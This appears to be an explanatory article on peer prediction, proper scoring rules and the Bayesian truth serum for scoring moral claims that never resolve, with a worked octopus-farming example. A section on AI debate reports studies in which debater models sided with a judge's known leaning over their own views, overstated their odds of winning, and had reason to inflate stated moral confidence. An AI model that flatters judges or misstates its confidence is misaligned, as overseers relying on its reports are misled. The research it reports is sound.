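# Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum for scoring moral claims that never resolve

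## Why can a moral claim not be scored like a forecast?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are methods of paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check the answers. A person's pay depends on how their report relates to other people's reports, because no correct answer is available to compare it with. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such methods, designed for uses including long-range forecasts, data labelling and surveys about private behaviour. Moral claims are harder to score this way. Ordinary forecasting, where paying for honesty is a solved problem, shows what these methods have to replace.

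### Paying for an honest forecast

Paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened rewards her for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming and collecting beliefs under practical constraints, explains why. Suppose she believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, she can expect to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she can expect 0.70, because she gets 1 when the sun shines and nothing otherwise.

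In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed an early proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting the probability she actually holds.

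Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a yes-or-no event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her penalty under the Brier rule is (p − y)². Under the logarithmic rule, it is −log of the probability she gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general definition of a proper rule. Let S(p, q) be the penalty that a forecaster expects if she believes the probability is q and states p. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Both the Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

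Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and compare four things she might say (logarithms are natural ones).

| Stated chance of rain | Brier penalty if it rains | Brier penalty if it stays dry | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
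| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 90% instead lowers her Brier penalty by 0.08 if it rains and raises it by 0.32 if it stays dry. The possible increase is four times the possible reduction, but she thinks rain is only a little more than twice as likely as a dry day, so reporting 90% raises her expected penalty. In general, if she believes the probability of rain is q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from her own uncertainty, which she can't change on the day. The second is the added penalty for reporting something other than what she believes, and it is zero only when p = q.

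The first term matters too, because it shrinks as she learns more. If an hour with the radar images moves her honest belief from 70% to 95%, her expected penalty falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) accordingly say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty. Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts, from a period when it rained three times. His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

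The basic result stands, with two qualifications. The argument assumes that forecasters care about their average score. Someone who badly wants to avoid a large loss may move her report towards 50%, and Lehmann notes that a growing literature tries to relax the assumption. The choice of rule also matters when forecasters are imperfect, since two proper rules can rank the same pair differently. The logarithmic rule penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily, as the last row of the table shows.

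### The missing outcome

The scoring table has one column for rain and one for a dry day, so the forecaster has no score until somebody checks the rain gauge the next evening. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) sets up the theory as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the penalty follows.

Suppose someone states 90% confidence that farming octopuses for food is wrong. The Brier penalty is 0.01 if the claim is true (y = 1) and 0.81 if it is false (y = 0), but nobody can tell which penalty applies because no later observation reveals y. Averaging over hundreds of moral claims does not help, since y is missing for each of them. The organiser could set y by personal opinion, but that would change the question, and respondents would then minimise their expected penalty by reporting their probability that the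 organiser thinks octopus farming is wrong.

A question resolves when it receives an answer that everyone involved accepts for scoring. Many questions besides moral ones fail to resolve, for reasons that call for different remedies.

Some answers can be checked, but checking them all would take too much time or money. An instructor could mark every piece of homework in a large course but does not have the time. A funder could rerun ten published experiments to see which hold up but can afford only one. The ordinary scoring rules still work in these cases with little change. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant, and a fixed chance of being checked has the same effect. If the organiser checks one report in ten, chosen at random, the rain forecaster's expected penalty is 0.021 for honesty and 0.025 for saying 90%. Honesty still has the lower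 expected penalty, but the difference is a tenth of what it was when every report was checked. The organiser can restore the difference by making the stakes ten times as large.

Other questions resolve too late to reward the forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. An organiser can promise to pay at the end of the century, but hardly any of the forecasters will be alive to collect. Lehmann describes a case in which the outcome itself prevents payment. An employee who is paid after the quarter ends, and only if the firm survives, does best to report zero risk of bankruptcy. Some questions never resolve, even though everyone agrees on what an answer would look like. A government either imposes a mask mandate or does not, so nobody can count the deaths that would have followed the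 other choice. Karger and colleagues consider this a main reason why forecasting tournaments have played such a small part in policy debates.

There is no agreed answer to whether octopus farming is wrong, and no agreed way of getting one. Even if researchers settled every factual question about it, including how much the animals suffer, how they die and what the farms do to wild fish stocks, two people could accept all the findings and still disagree about whether the farming is wrong. More money or time would not settle the matter, because they do not agree on what would count as settling it. An organiser can separate out the factual parts of a moral dispute and score those in the ordinary way once the evidence is in, but this leaves the moral verdict unscored.

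Moral claims may still have truth values, which philosophers dispute, but the scoring problem is the same either way. A moral fact cannot serve as the outcome y if people cannot agree on how to read it. Scoring moral claims therefore lacks what this literature calls ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the reports being scored.

### AI debate and stated moral confidence

Such a score would be useful in AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In this zero-sum game, two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who is human in the original proposal, then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument unaided will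 recognise it once the opponent points it out. This depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from methods, also called debate, in which several models talk in rounds and then take a majority vote.

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so that researchers can check whether judges end up closer to the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about obscure scientific and technological developments. They picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Most of the same team had earlier tried debate on moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester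 and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the judge's accuracy could not be computed for these questions. The researchers measured each model's prior beliefs by checking which stance it kept to under repeated and reworded questions, then looked at which side it chose to argue. When they described a judge who leaned the other way, the models tended to pick the judge's side over their own.

That result bears on how far to trust a debater's account of its own views. Stated moral confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a debater attaches to a moral claim, such as "I am 90% confident that this is wrong". A judge short of time or expertise would like to rely on that number. If it is honest, the judge can infer from 55% that the case is close, even after a rousing speech, or from 95% that the debater has found little on the other side. But a debater who wants to win has a motive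 to inflate the number. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that people treat a confidently stated opinion as more informative, and that this effect is strong enough for the opinion to sway a group.

For factual questions, researchers can test whether a model's confidence deserves this trust by checking its calibration, meaning whether it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measures calibration, using Brier scores among other measures, on exam-style question sets with answer keys, and finds some recent models well calibrated on the easier sets. Moral claims about octopus farming have no answer key, and good calibration on science questions may not carry over to them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a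 model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a reading of its internal uncertainty. The paper's tests also leave out subjective advice.

It is sometimes possible to detect misplaced confidence without knowing the answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue policy motions and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. Two opponents' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. The models were from early 2025, and they rated their chance of winning rather than their confidence in the claim. A similar check on a moral claim would expose a debater who gives 90% to "wrong" and 40% to "not wrong", but not one who reports 90% and 10% while believing 60% and 40%. Those reports are consistent, so detecting the lie requires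 information from outside them.

### The octopus example

Other people's reports are the obvious substitute for an outcome, and a small example shows what information they contain. Each judge in a large, careful pool has considered the claim "It is wrong to farm octopuses for food" and judged the farming wrong or not wrong. The pool is in one of two states, equally likely at the outset. In state A, 90% of the judges think the farming is wrong, and in state B, 50% do. No judge knows which state holds, and within each state the judges' verdicts are independent.

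States A and B describe how many judges hold a view. Neither implies that octopus farming is wrong, that it is permissible, or that there is a fact of the matter. If a reliable poll showed that state A held, everyone would learn that the claim is widely accepted, but they could still argue about whether it is true. Even when there is a fact of the matter, the majority can be wrong about it. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) cites earlier results showing that most members of an arbitrarily large group may favour the false answer, even though each has independent evidence.

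A respondent's signal is her private information. In the example, it is her own considered verdict, which is evidence about everyone else's. Averaged over the two states, 70% of judges find the farming wrong, with 45 of those percentage points coming from state A and 25 from state B. A judge who finds it wrong should put a probability of 45/70, or about 64%, on state A. A judge who finds it acceptable should put 5/30, or about 17%, on state A.

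Those calculations work only if both judges start from the same numbers. This assumption, called a common prior, means that all respondents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same signals. In the octopus case, two judges can disagree completely about the ethics and still share a common prior, as long as they agree that A and B were equally likely and that the shares are 90% and 50%. Real people may not agree even on that much, since an animal-rights campaigner and a fishmonger might well start with different guesses about what the public thinks.

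Under a proper scoring rule with a real outcome, the rain forecaster does best by being honest whatever other forecasters do. Once her pay depends on other people's reports, her best report can depend on theirs. A mechanism can then offer a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is each respondent's best strategy provided the others are honest. Karger and colleagues describe an equilibrium in terms of prizes, where no forecaster could win more by changing only her own forecast. A truthful equilibrium is a weaker guarantee because it doesn't cover what to do if the others are lying, and Lehmann concludes that bets and proper scoring rules are the better tool whenever the truth is available. It isn't available for the octopus claim, so an organiser has only the judges' reports and the gap between 64% and 17%, which illustrates that judges who disagree about the claim should also disagree about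 what the next judge is likely to say.

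## How can a report be scored against another person's report?

The simplest way to score one person's answer against another's is output agreement, which rewards both people when their answers match. The ESP game used this rule to collect labels for over a hundred million images. Two players typed words for the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) asked what players reveal in such a game when they care about their scores. A player who recognises a woodcock does better to type "bird", since her partner may not know the species.

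The same thing happens with the octopus claim. Suppose the organiser pays a judge £1 if her verdict matches that of a randomly chosen peer. A judge who finds the farming acceptable (call her the dissenter) gives state A a probability of 1/6, so she expects the peer to say "wrong" with probability 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.5, or about 0.567. The dissenter earns 43p on average by being honest and 57p by lying, so she says "wrong". A judge who finds the farming wrong expects a peer to agree with probability 0.757, so she says "wrong" too. The organiser hears "wrong" from everybody, so he can't tell state A from state B. Lehmann calls such games disguised guessing games, in which players do best by guessing the majority opinion.

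Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement can reliably elicit only common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. In one of their examples, both players are certain of the right answer but give the wrong one because neither can be sure what the other will say. They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee anything more specific without assumptions about how the players' information is related, so every method that does better than output agreement depends on such assumptions.

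### Scoring the prediction that a verdict implies

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the peer-prediction method, which pays a dissenter for honesty. They were thinking mainly of product reviews, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded seller is tempted to hide it.

Each judge still reports only her verdict. The organiser knows the common prior and uses it to work out what a judge with that verdict should expect a peer to say. A report of "wrong" implies a 0.757 chance that a peer says "wrong", and a report of "not wrong" implies a 0.567 chance. The organiser then takes another judge's verdict as the reference report and uses a proper scoring rule to score the implied prediction against it, as a weather forecast is scored against the actual weather.

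Reversing the sign of the logarithmic penalty turns it into a score, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

| Report | Implied chance that a peer says "wrong" | Score if the peer says "wrong" | Score if the peer says "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0.757 | −0.278 | −1.415 |
| "Not wrong" | 0.567 | −0.568 | −0.836 |

The dissenter believes the chance that a peer disagrees with her is 0.567. Her expected score is 0.567 × (−0.568) + 0.433 × (−0.836), or about −0.684, if she is honest, and 0.567 × (−0.278) + 0.433 × (−1.415), or about −0.771, if she lies. So she should now be honest, even though she expects most peers to disagree with her. A judge who finds the farming wrong also does better to be honest, with an expected score of −0.554 against −0.633 for lying. In Miller and colleagues' product example, an honest bad review scores −0.69 on average and a false good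 one −0.75.

The table also shows that the method raises the threshold for saying "wrong". Under output agreement, a judge should say "wrong" if she thinks more than half of her peers will. Under these scores, the threshold is about two-thirds, which falls between the dissenter's estimate of 0.567 and the other judges' 0.757. Saying "not wrong" is the cautious choice because the loss is smaller if the peer disagrees.

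A judge who just says "wrong" without thinking can expect a score of −0.619. Judges who think first and report honestly average −0.593, which is only 0.026 points higher. Because careful thought takes effort, Miller and colleagues make up for the small difference by raising the stakes, as an organiser can when few forecasts are checked. At £1,000 a point, a judge can expect £26 more for thinking first and reporting honestly. Higher stakes can also outweigh a judge's private reason for preferring one answer, such as wanting to look compassionate, as long as the organiser has some idea of how strong that reason is. The organiser can add a constant to the payments so that nobody owes money.

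### What the organiser has to know

The method needs a signal that changes a judge's beliefs about her peers. Miller and colleagues call this stochastic relevance, and show that in their model it fails only by coincidence. This condition can fail more easily for a well-known moral dispute. If a reliable poll has already shown that the pool is in state A, every judge expects 90% of her peers to say "wrong", whatever she thinks. The two reports then imply the same prediction and earn the same score, so the method can't reward honesty. It works best on claims where judges are unsure what other people think.

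The organiser must also know the prior, and the judges must share it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, which is feasible for a shop with thousands of old reviews, but a new moral claim has no such record. Mistakes about the prior can make lying score better than honesty. Suppose a fishmonger finds octopus farming wrong but believes, from talking to customers, that only 60% of the judges will say so, which is below the two-thirds needed for honesty to score better. He then expects an average of −0.733 for answering honestly and −0.675 for answering "not wrong", so he does better by lying. One remedy is to ask judges what they expect others to say, as the Bayesian truth serum does.

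A judge may also have a separate hint about the reference judge's opinion. Miller and colleagues compare such a judge to the "Yes Man" in Canice Prendergast's economic model, an employee who knows something about the business and something about what his boss thinks of it. No scoring rule can get him to report what he knows about the business without mixing in what he knows about his boss's opinion. A moral judge who learns that the panel came from a vegan society is in much the same position.

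The method in *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) needs less information. The organiser has to know roughly how common each answer is, but not how a judge's own view should change her expectations. A match pays more when the matching answer is rare. In the octopus example, a match on "wrong" would pay 1/0.7, or 1.43, and one on "not wrong" 1/0.3, or 3.33. The dissenter expects 1.44 for honesty and 0.81 for lying. Honesty pays her more because her own verdict has raised her estimate of how many people share it from 30% to 43%. Faltings and colleagues call a change of belief self-predicting if the answer a person holds is the one whose estimated frequency rises most in proportion. In their example, a customer who dislikes a popular product can still believe that most buyers are satisfied, provided that his bad experience makes dissatisfaction seem more common than it did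 before.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Under these scoring rules, honesty is the best reply to honest peers, but it is not the only equilibrium. Suppose all the octopus judges say "wrong" without thinking. Under the 2005 method, each scores −0.278, and anyone who switches to "not wrong" drops to −0.568. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. The judges also score much higher than they would by being honest, which averages −0.593, and with less effort.

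Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem, because Waggoner and Chen show that practically every mechanism without a known answer has an uninformative equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a stronger result for two people answering one yes-or-no question. If a mechanism asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium pays more than honesty. The paper adds that a payment scheme could even do harm by giving otherwise honest people a reason to look for the best-paid strategy.

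Miller and colleagues anticipated collusion and suggested choosing the reference judge at random after the reports are in, watching for suspicious patterns, and funding each judge's score out of another judge's so that the group can't get richer together. The last measure removes the extra money from the uninformative equilibrium, but everyone then nets zero on average whether they are honest or not, and lazy judges still save effort. A later version of the 2005 method pays more for honesty than for any other equilibrium, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the organiser must still know the full prior.

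### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

An organiser needs several questions to tell judges who agree because they have thought about a question from judges who always give the same answer. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards judges for agreeing on the same question, then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each judge gives each answer.

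Suppose two judges each say whether it is wrong to farm octopuses, to sell a kidney and to read a partner's messages. The organiser secretly makes octopus farming the bonus question. Each judge gains a point if their two verdicts on it match. Each loses a point if the first judge's verdict on kidneys matches the second judge's verdict on messages. Those two verdicts concern different claims, so how often they match depends only on the judges' general habits.

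Suppose each claim has its own pool of opinion with the same odds as the octopus pool. Two honest judges agree about the same claim 66% of the time, and their verdicts on different claims match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so each earns 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08 points on average. If both always say "wrong", they always gain the point and lose it again, so they score zero. They also score zero on average if they toss coins.

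With the subtraction, the dissenter also does better by reporting honestly. She doesn't know which claim carries the bonus, so she has to consider both possibilities. If she says "not wrong", she matches a peer's verdict on the same claim with probability 0.433 and on a different claim with probability 0.30, a net gain of 0.133. If she says "wrong", the probabilities are 0.567 and 0.70, a net loss of 0.133. The organiser can set the payments without knowing any of these probabilities.

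Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, for yes-or-no questions, people earn the most in the equilibrium where everyone works hard and reports honestly. Their model assumes that each question has a true answer, which careful people are more likely than not to get right. Shnayder and colleagues rely only on the correlation between people's signals, so their version can apply to moral verdicts whether or not moral claims have true answers.

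They also extend the idea to more than two answers. For any pair of verdicts i and j, let

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the first judge holds i and the second holds j about the same claim, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the verdicts were unrelated. For octopus farming, Δ is +0.04 for each kind of agreement and −0.04 for each kind of disagreement. An honest pair's expected payment under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is the sum of Δ over the exact matches, which again comes to 0.08.

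Exact matching can reward inaccurate reports when answers come in degrees. If one judge thinks octopus farming is seriously wrong, a peer is more likely than usual to think it mildly wrong, so Δ is positive for that pair of answers too. Judges can then earn more by reporting the same grade for both views. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 assessments that students on 17 online courses had made of each other's work. Most of the questions with three or more possible grades did not meet the condition that exact matching needs.

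Their correlated agreement mechanism awards a point for any pair of answers with positive Δ and still subtracts the chance term. When judges are honest, their expected score adds up every positive Δ and none of the negative ones, so no strategy can score higher. Answering without looking at the claim scores strictly lower. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. The organiser has to know which pairs are positively correlated, or estimate this from a large number of reports.

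Some dishonest strategies can still earn the same score as honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that, when the other person is honest, honesty scores strictly higher if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other person's answers. Suppose "seriously wrong" and "mildly wrong" are each positively correlated with both of those answers from the other person, and negatively correlated with "not wrong". A judge then loses nothing by swapping one for the other. This could be a serious weakness for scoring stated moral confidence, because "90% sure" and "70% sure" may well go together with the same answers from peers. The score would then reward a debater for choosing the right side but not for stating the right level of confidence.

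### Paying for information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why these different payments work. It proposes paying each person according to the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If she distorts what she knows before reporting it, she can lose information about the peer's reports but cannot add any, so with a suitable measure of mutual information the distortion never raises her pay.

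The octopus scores fit this account. A person who always predicted that a peer would say "wrong" with probability 70% would average −0.611 under the logarithmic rule. Honest judges average −0.593, and the difference of 0.018 is the mutual information between two judges' verdicts. A measure based instead on the total variation distance between probability distributions gives 0.08, the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment.

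When there are many similar questions, Kong and Schoenebeck show how to pay people so that honesty maximises each person's expected pay whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, although honesty earns strictly more than other strategies only if at least one other person is telling the truth. However, if everyone swaps "wrong" and "not wrong", their reports are as informative as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism can pay strictly more for honesty than for such relabelling unless it uses knowledge of the prior. This seems a minor worry in practice, since people would have to coordinate on the swap and would gain nothing from it.

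Their guarantee assumes an unlimited supply of questions. Yuqing Kong later obtained the same guarantee with a finite number, using a mechanism based on determinants. The probabilities of two judges' verdicts form a square table. If both say "wrong" with probability 0.53, both say "not wrong" with probability 0.13, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.17, the determinant is 0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.04. Whatever the other judge does, a judge who misreports multiplies this by the determinant of her own reporting strategy, which is at most 1 in absolute value. If she turns a third of her "not wrong" verdicts into "wrong", the determinant falls by a third, and if she always says "wrong", it falls to zero. The mechanism estimates the square of the determinant by multiplying the results from two separate batches of questions, so four yes-or-no questions are enough.

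These methods all require a verdict, but a debater who states moral confidence gives a probability. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, score probabilities directly. They treat a peer's report as an unreliable reading of the true answer and correct for its errors. Suppose the rain gauge is broken and a neighbour, who is wrong 20% of the time whether or not it rained, says whether it rained. A 70% forecast of rain should have a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it rained and 0.49 if it did not. The corrected penalty is (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.6 = −0.043 when the neighbour says "rain", and (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09)/0.6 = 0.623 when the neighbour says "dry". If it did rain, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as with a working gauge.

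Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from the pattern of reports across many questions. The organiser also has to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their method's scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did.

This method relies more than the others on there being a true answer. It assumes that people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed, so anything their reports have in common comes from the truth. The octopus judges' verdicts are independent once the state of the pool is fixed, so the hidden fact behind their agreement is whether the pool is in state A. A debater scored this way would therefore be rewarded for judging how widespread an opinion is, even if the organiser described the hidden fact as moral truth.

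### A cheap shared cue

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can skip the careful work without giving the same answer every time. Students who grade each other's essays can see at a glance how long an essay is and how many grammatical mistakes it contains. If they all grade by length, their grades agree on each essay and vary from one essay to the next, just as careful grades would, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't catch them.

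Suppose the octopus judges all follow a shared cue that points to "wrong" on a random 70% of claims. The table compares three kinds of behaviour under three of the payment rules.

| What the judges do | Output agreement | 2005 peer prediction, logarithmic rule | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think and report honestly | 0.66 | −0.593 | 0.08 |
| Always say "wrong" | 1 | −0.278 | 0 |
| Follow the shared cue | 1 | −0.446 | 0.42 |

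The subtraction deals with the judges who always say "wrong", but it pays followers of the cue five times as much as honest judges. Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any mechanism that scores three or more people only on their reports, without using knowledge of how their signals are distributed, there are situations in which honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. If careful judgment takes effort and following the cue takes none, there are situations in which every participant is better off following the cue. This is because a cue can have the same statistical pattern as careful judgments, so following it earns the same pay with less effort. Liu and colleagues accept this point and assume that there is no such side information.

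Judges can respond to many cues in a moral claim, such as its political tone, whether it condemns a large company, or what people like them are currently expected to say. Essay length is plainly different from essay quality, but these cues are harder to separate from a considered moral judgment. A judge may rely on her politics to avoid thinking about octopus farming, or her politics may reflect what she has concluded about animals and markets over many years, and she would be paid the same either way.

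Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. The organiser obtains a trusted report, such as a teaching assistant's grade, on a random fraction of the items and pays people for agreeing with it. Everyone gets a flat fee for the other items. Suppose careful judging takes £3 worth of effort per item and a match on a checked item pays £20. If careful judges match the trusted report 80% of the time and people who follow a cue match it 50% of the time, careful judging earns £6 more on average per checked item. Checking half the items is then enough to cover the effort of judging carefully, whatever anyone else does.

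Gao and colleagues show that using peer prediction on the unchecked items makes things worse. Under mild conditions, for every such mechanism they knew of, the organiser needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium with peer prediction as to make it each person's best strategy with a flat fee. Peer prediction rewards people for agreeing with the group, so when the group is following a cue, the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort involved. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as too wasteful on a large scale. The theorem doesn't establish how expensive checking is, but it gives reason to doubt that peer prediction would reduce the number of checks.

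A teaching assistant's grade is a reasonable standard for checking other people's grades of an essay. No one has comparable authority on the ethics of octopus farming, and if the organiser checks judges against a trusted philosopher, they have a reason to predict the philosopher's answer instead of reporting their own view.

### Are moral questions alike enough?

Methods that use many questions assume that the questions are interchangeable before anyone considers them individually. Shnayder and colleagues require that two tasks differ only in the signals people get from them. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption and defend it using the example of studies from one journal. A forecaster may know how often that journal's findings replicate, and then learns something about each study by reading it.

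Judges can tell moral claims apart much sooner, because anyone can see that a claim about octopuses will divide people differently from a claim about cheating a blind customer. This can bring back the penalty for dissent. Suppose the octopus claim appears in a mixed batch in which judges say "wrong" to the other claims only 40% of the time. The dissenter now expects 0.433 − 0.60 = −0.167 for honesty and 0.567 − 0.40 = +0.167 for lying. Because the organiser has subtracted the wrong baseline, the dissenter gets a higher expected score by saying that the farming is wrong.

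The method also needs the claims to be independent of one another, and a narrower batch may not meet this requirement. If the batch were fifty cases of animal farming that differ in species and conditions, a single principle might settle most of them. Suppose the pool is in state A for every claim or in state B for every claim. Two honest judges' verdicts then match 66% of the time on different claims as well as on the same one, so their expected payment is 0.66 − 0.66 = 0. A usable batch would need claims similar enough to share a baseline, with opinion on each varying separately. Grading essays or labelling pictures comes fairly close to this, but a list of moral claims would have to be built for the purpose, and an organiser who wants a score for one particular claim may have no suitable claims to put with it.

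## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward an honest minority view?

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004, can score answers to a single question without using other questions or past answers. Asked whether octopus farming is wrong, for example, each respondent gives a verdict and predicts what percentage of the pool will say "wrong". The respondents must still share a common prior, but the organiser no longer has to know it, because he can use their predictions instead.

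### Answers that are more common than predicted

A respondent's score has two parts. Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.) Everyone who gives answer k earns an information score of

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

which is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, adapted the serum for teams that divide a reward by rating one another. They illustrate it with an answer that half the respondents give. If the predictions averaged 25%, the answer is surprisingly common and scores log 2, or +0.69. If they averaged 75%, it scores −0.41.

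The second part is a prediction score. If yⱼ is the share that a respondent predicted for answer j, she receives

α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. It is the logarithmic rule for weather forecasts with the result of the poll as the outcome, so a judge does best to predict the share she really expects. The dissenter, who finds the farming acceptable, expects 57% of the pool to say "wrong". With α = 1, she would lose 0.37 points on average by predicting 90% instead. She might hope to make her own answer look surprising by predicting that few people will give it, but in a large pool one prediction hardly moves the geometric mean.

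### Why your own view is the best bet

The serum depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers asked undergraduates to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they predicted that 61% of other students would agree too, while those who refused predicted 30%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes argued that it need not be a mistake, because a person's own answer is a sample of one and it is rational to use it.

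The dissenter expects about 43% of the pool to share her view that the farming is not wrong. She also knows that judges who find it wrong expect only 24% to share her view, and she thinks those judges are the larger group, at 57%. So she expects the pool's typical prediction to be too low for "not wrong" and too high for "wrong". Judges who find the farming wrong likewise think that dissenters underestimate how common the "wrong" answer is, because each side has a piece of evidence that the other lacks.

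This is only the intuition, since the actual shares and the predictions both vary with the state of the pool. The proof uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the information score. Apart from an amount that is the same for every answer, the score for answer k is the average of

log P(actual state | k, s),

where s is the verdict of a randomly chosen peer. A judge who gives answer k is therefore scored as if she had forecast the state of the pool using two verdicts, k and her peer's. The logarithmic rule is proper, so she wants this forecast to match her beliefs, and it does so only if k is her real verdict.

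In the octopus example, two verdicts of "wrong" would justify a 76% probability for state A, one of each would justify 26%, and two verdicts of "not wrong" would justify 4%. In state A, 90% of peers say "wrong", so the forecast implied by answering "wrong" earns an average of 0.9 × log 0.76 + 0.1 × log 0.26, or about −0.38, while the one implied by "not wrong" averages about −1.52. This difference of 1.15 equals the difference between the two information scores in state A.

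### The octopus judges' scores

Suppose every judge reports honestly. Those who find the farming wrong predict that 75.7% of the pool will say so, and the dissenters predict 56.7%.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share who say "wrong" | 90% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "wrong" | 73.6% | 65.5% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "not wrong" | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Information score for "wrong" | +0.20 | −0.27 |
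| Information score for "not wrong" | −0.95 | +0.43 |

The dissenter thinks there is a 1/6 chance of state A. If she is honest, her expected information score is 1/6 × (−0.95) + 5/6 × 0.43, or about +0.20. If she lies, it is 1/6 × 0.20 + 5/6 × (−0.27), or about −0.19. A judge who finds the farming wrong thinks there is a 64% chance of state A and expects about +0.03 for honesty and −0.45 for lying. Both expect a higher score if they are honest, although the dissenter still expects most of the pool to disagree with her.

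Dissenters score well in state B, where half the pool shares their view but the pool predicted about a third. They score very badly in state A, where they are a small minority and the pool predicted more of them than there were. A dissenter's own verdict raises the probability she gives to state B, so the serum rewards her for honesty rather than for being in the minority.

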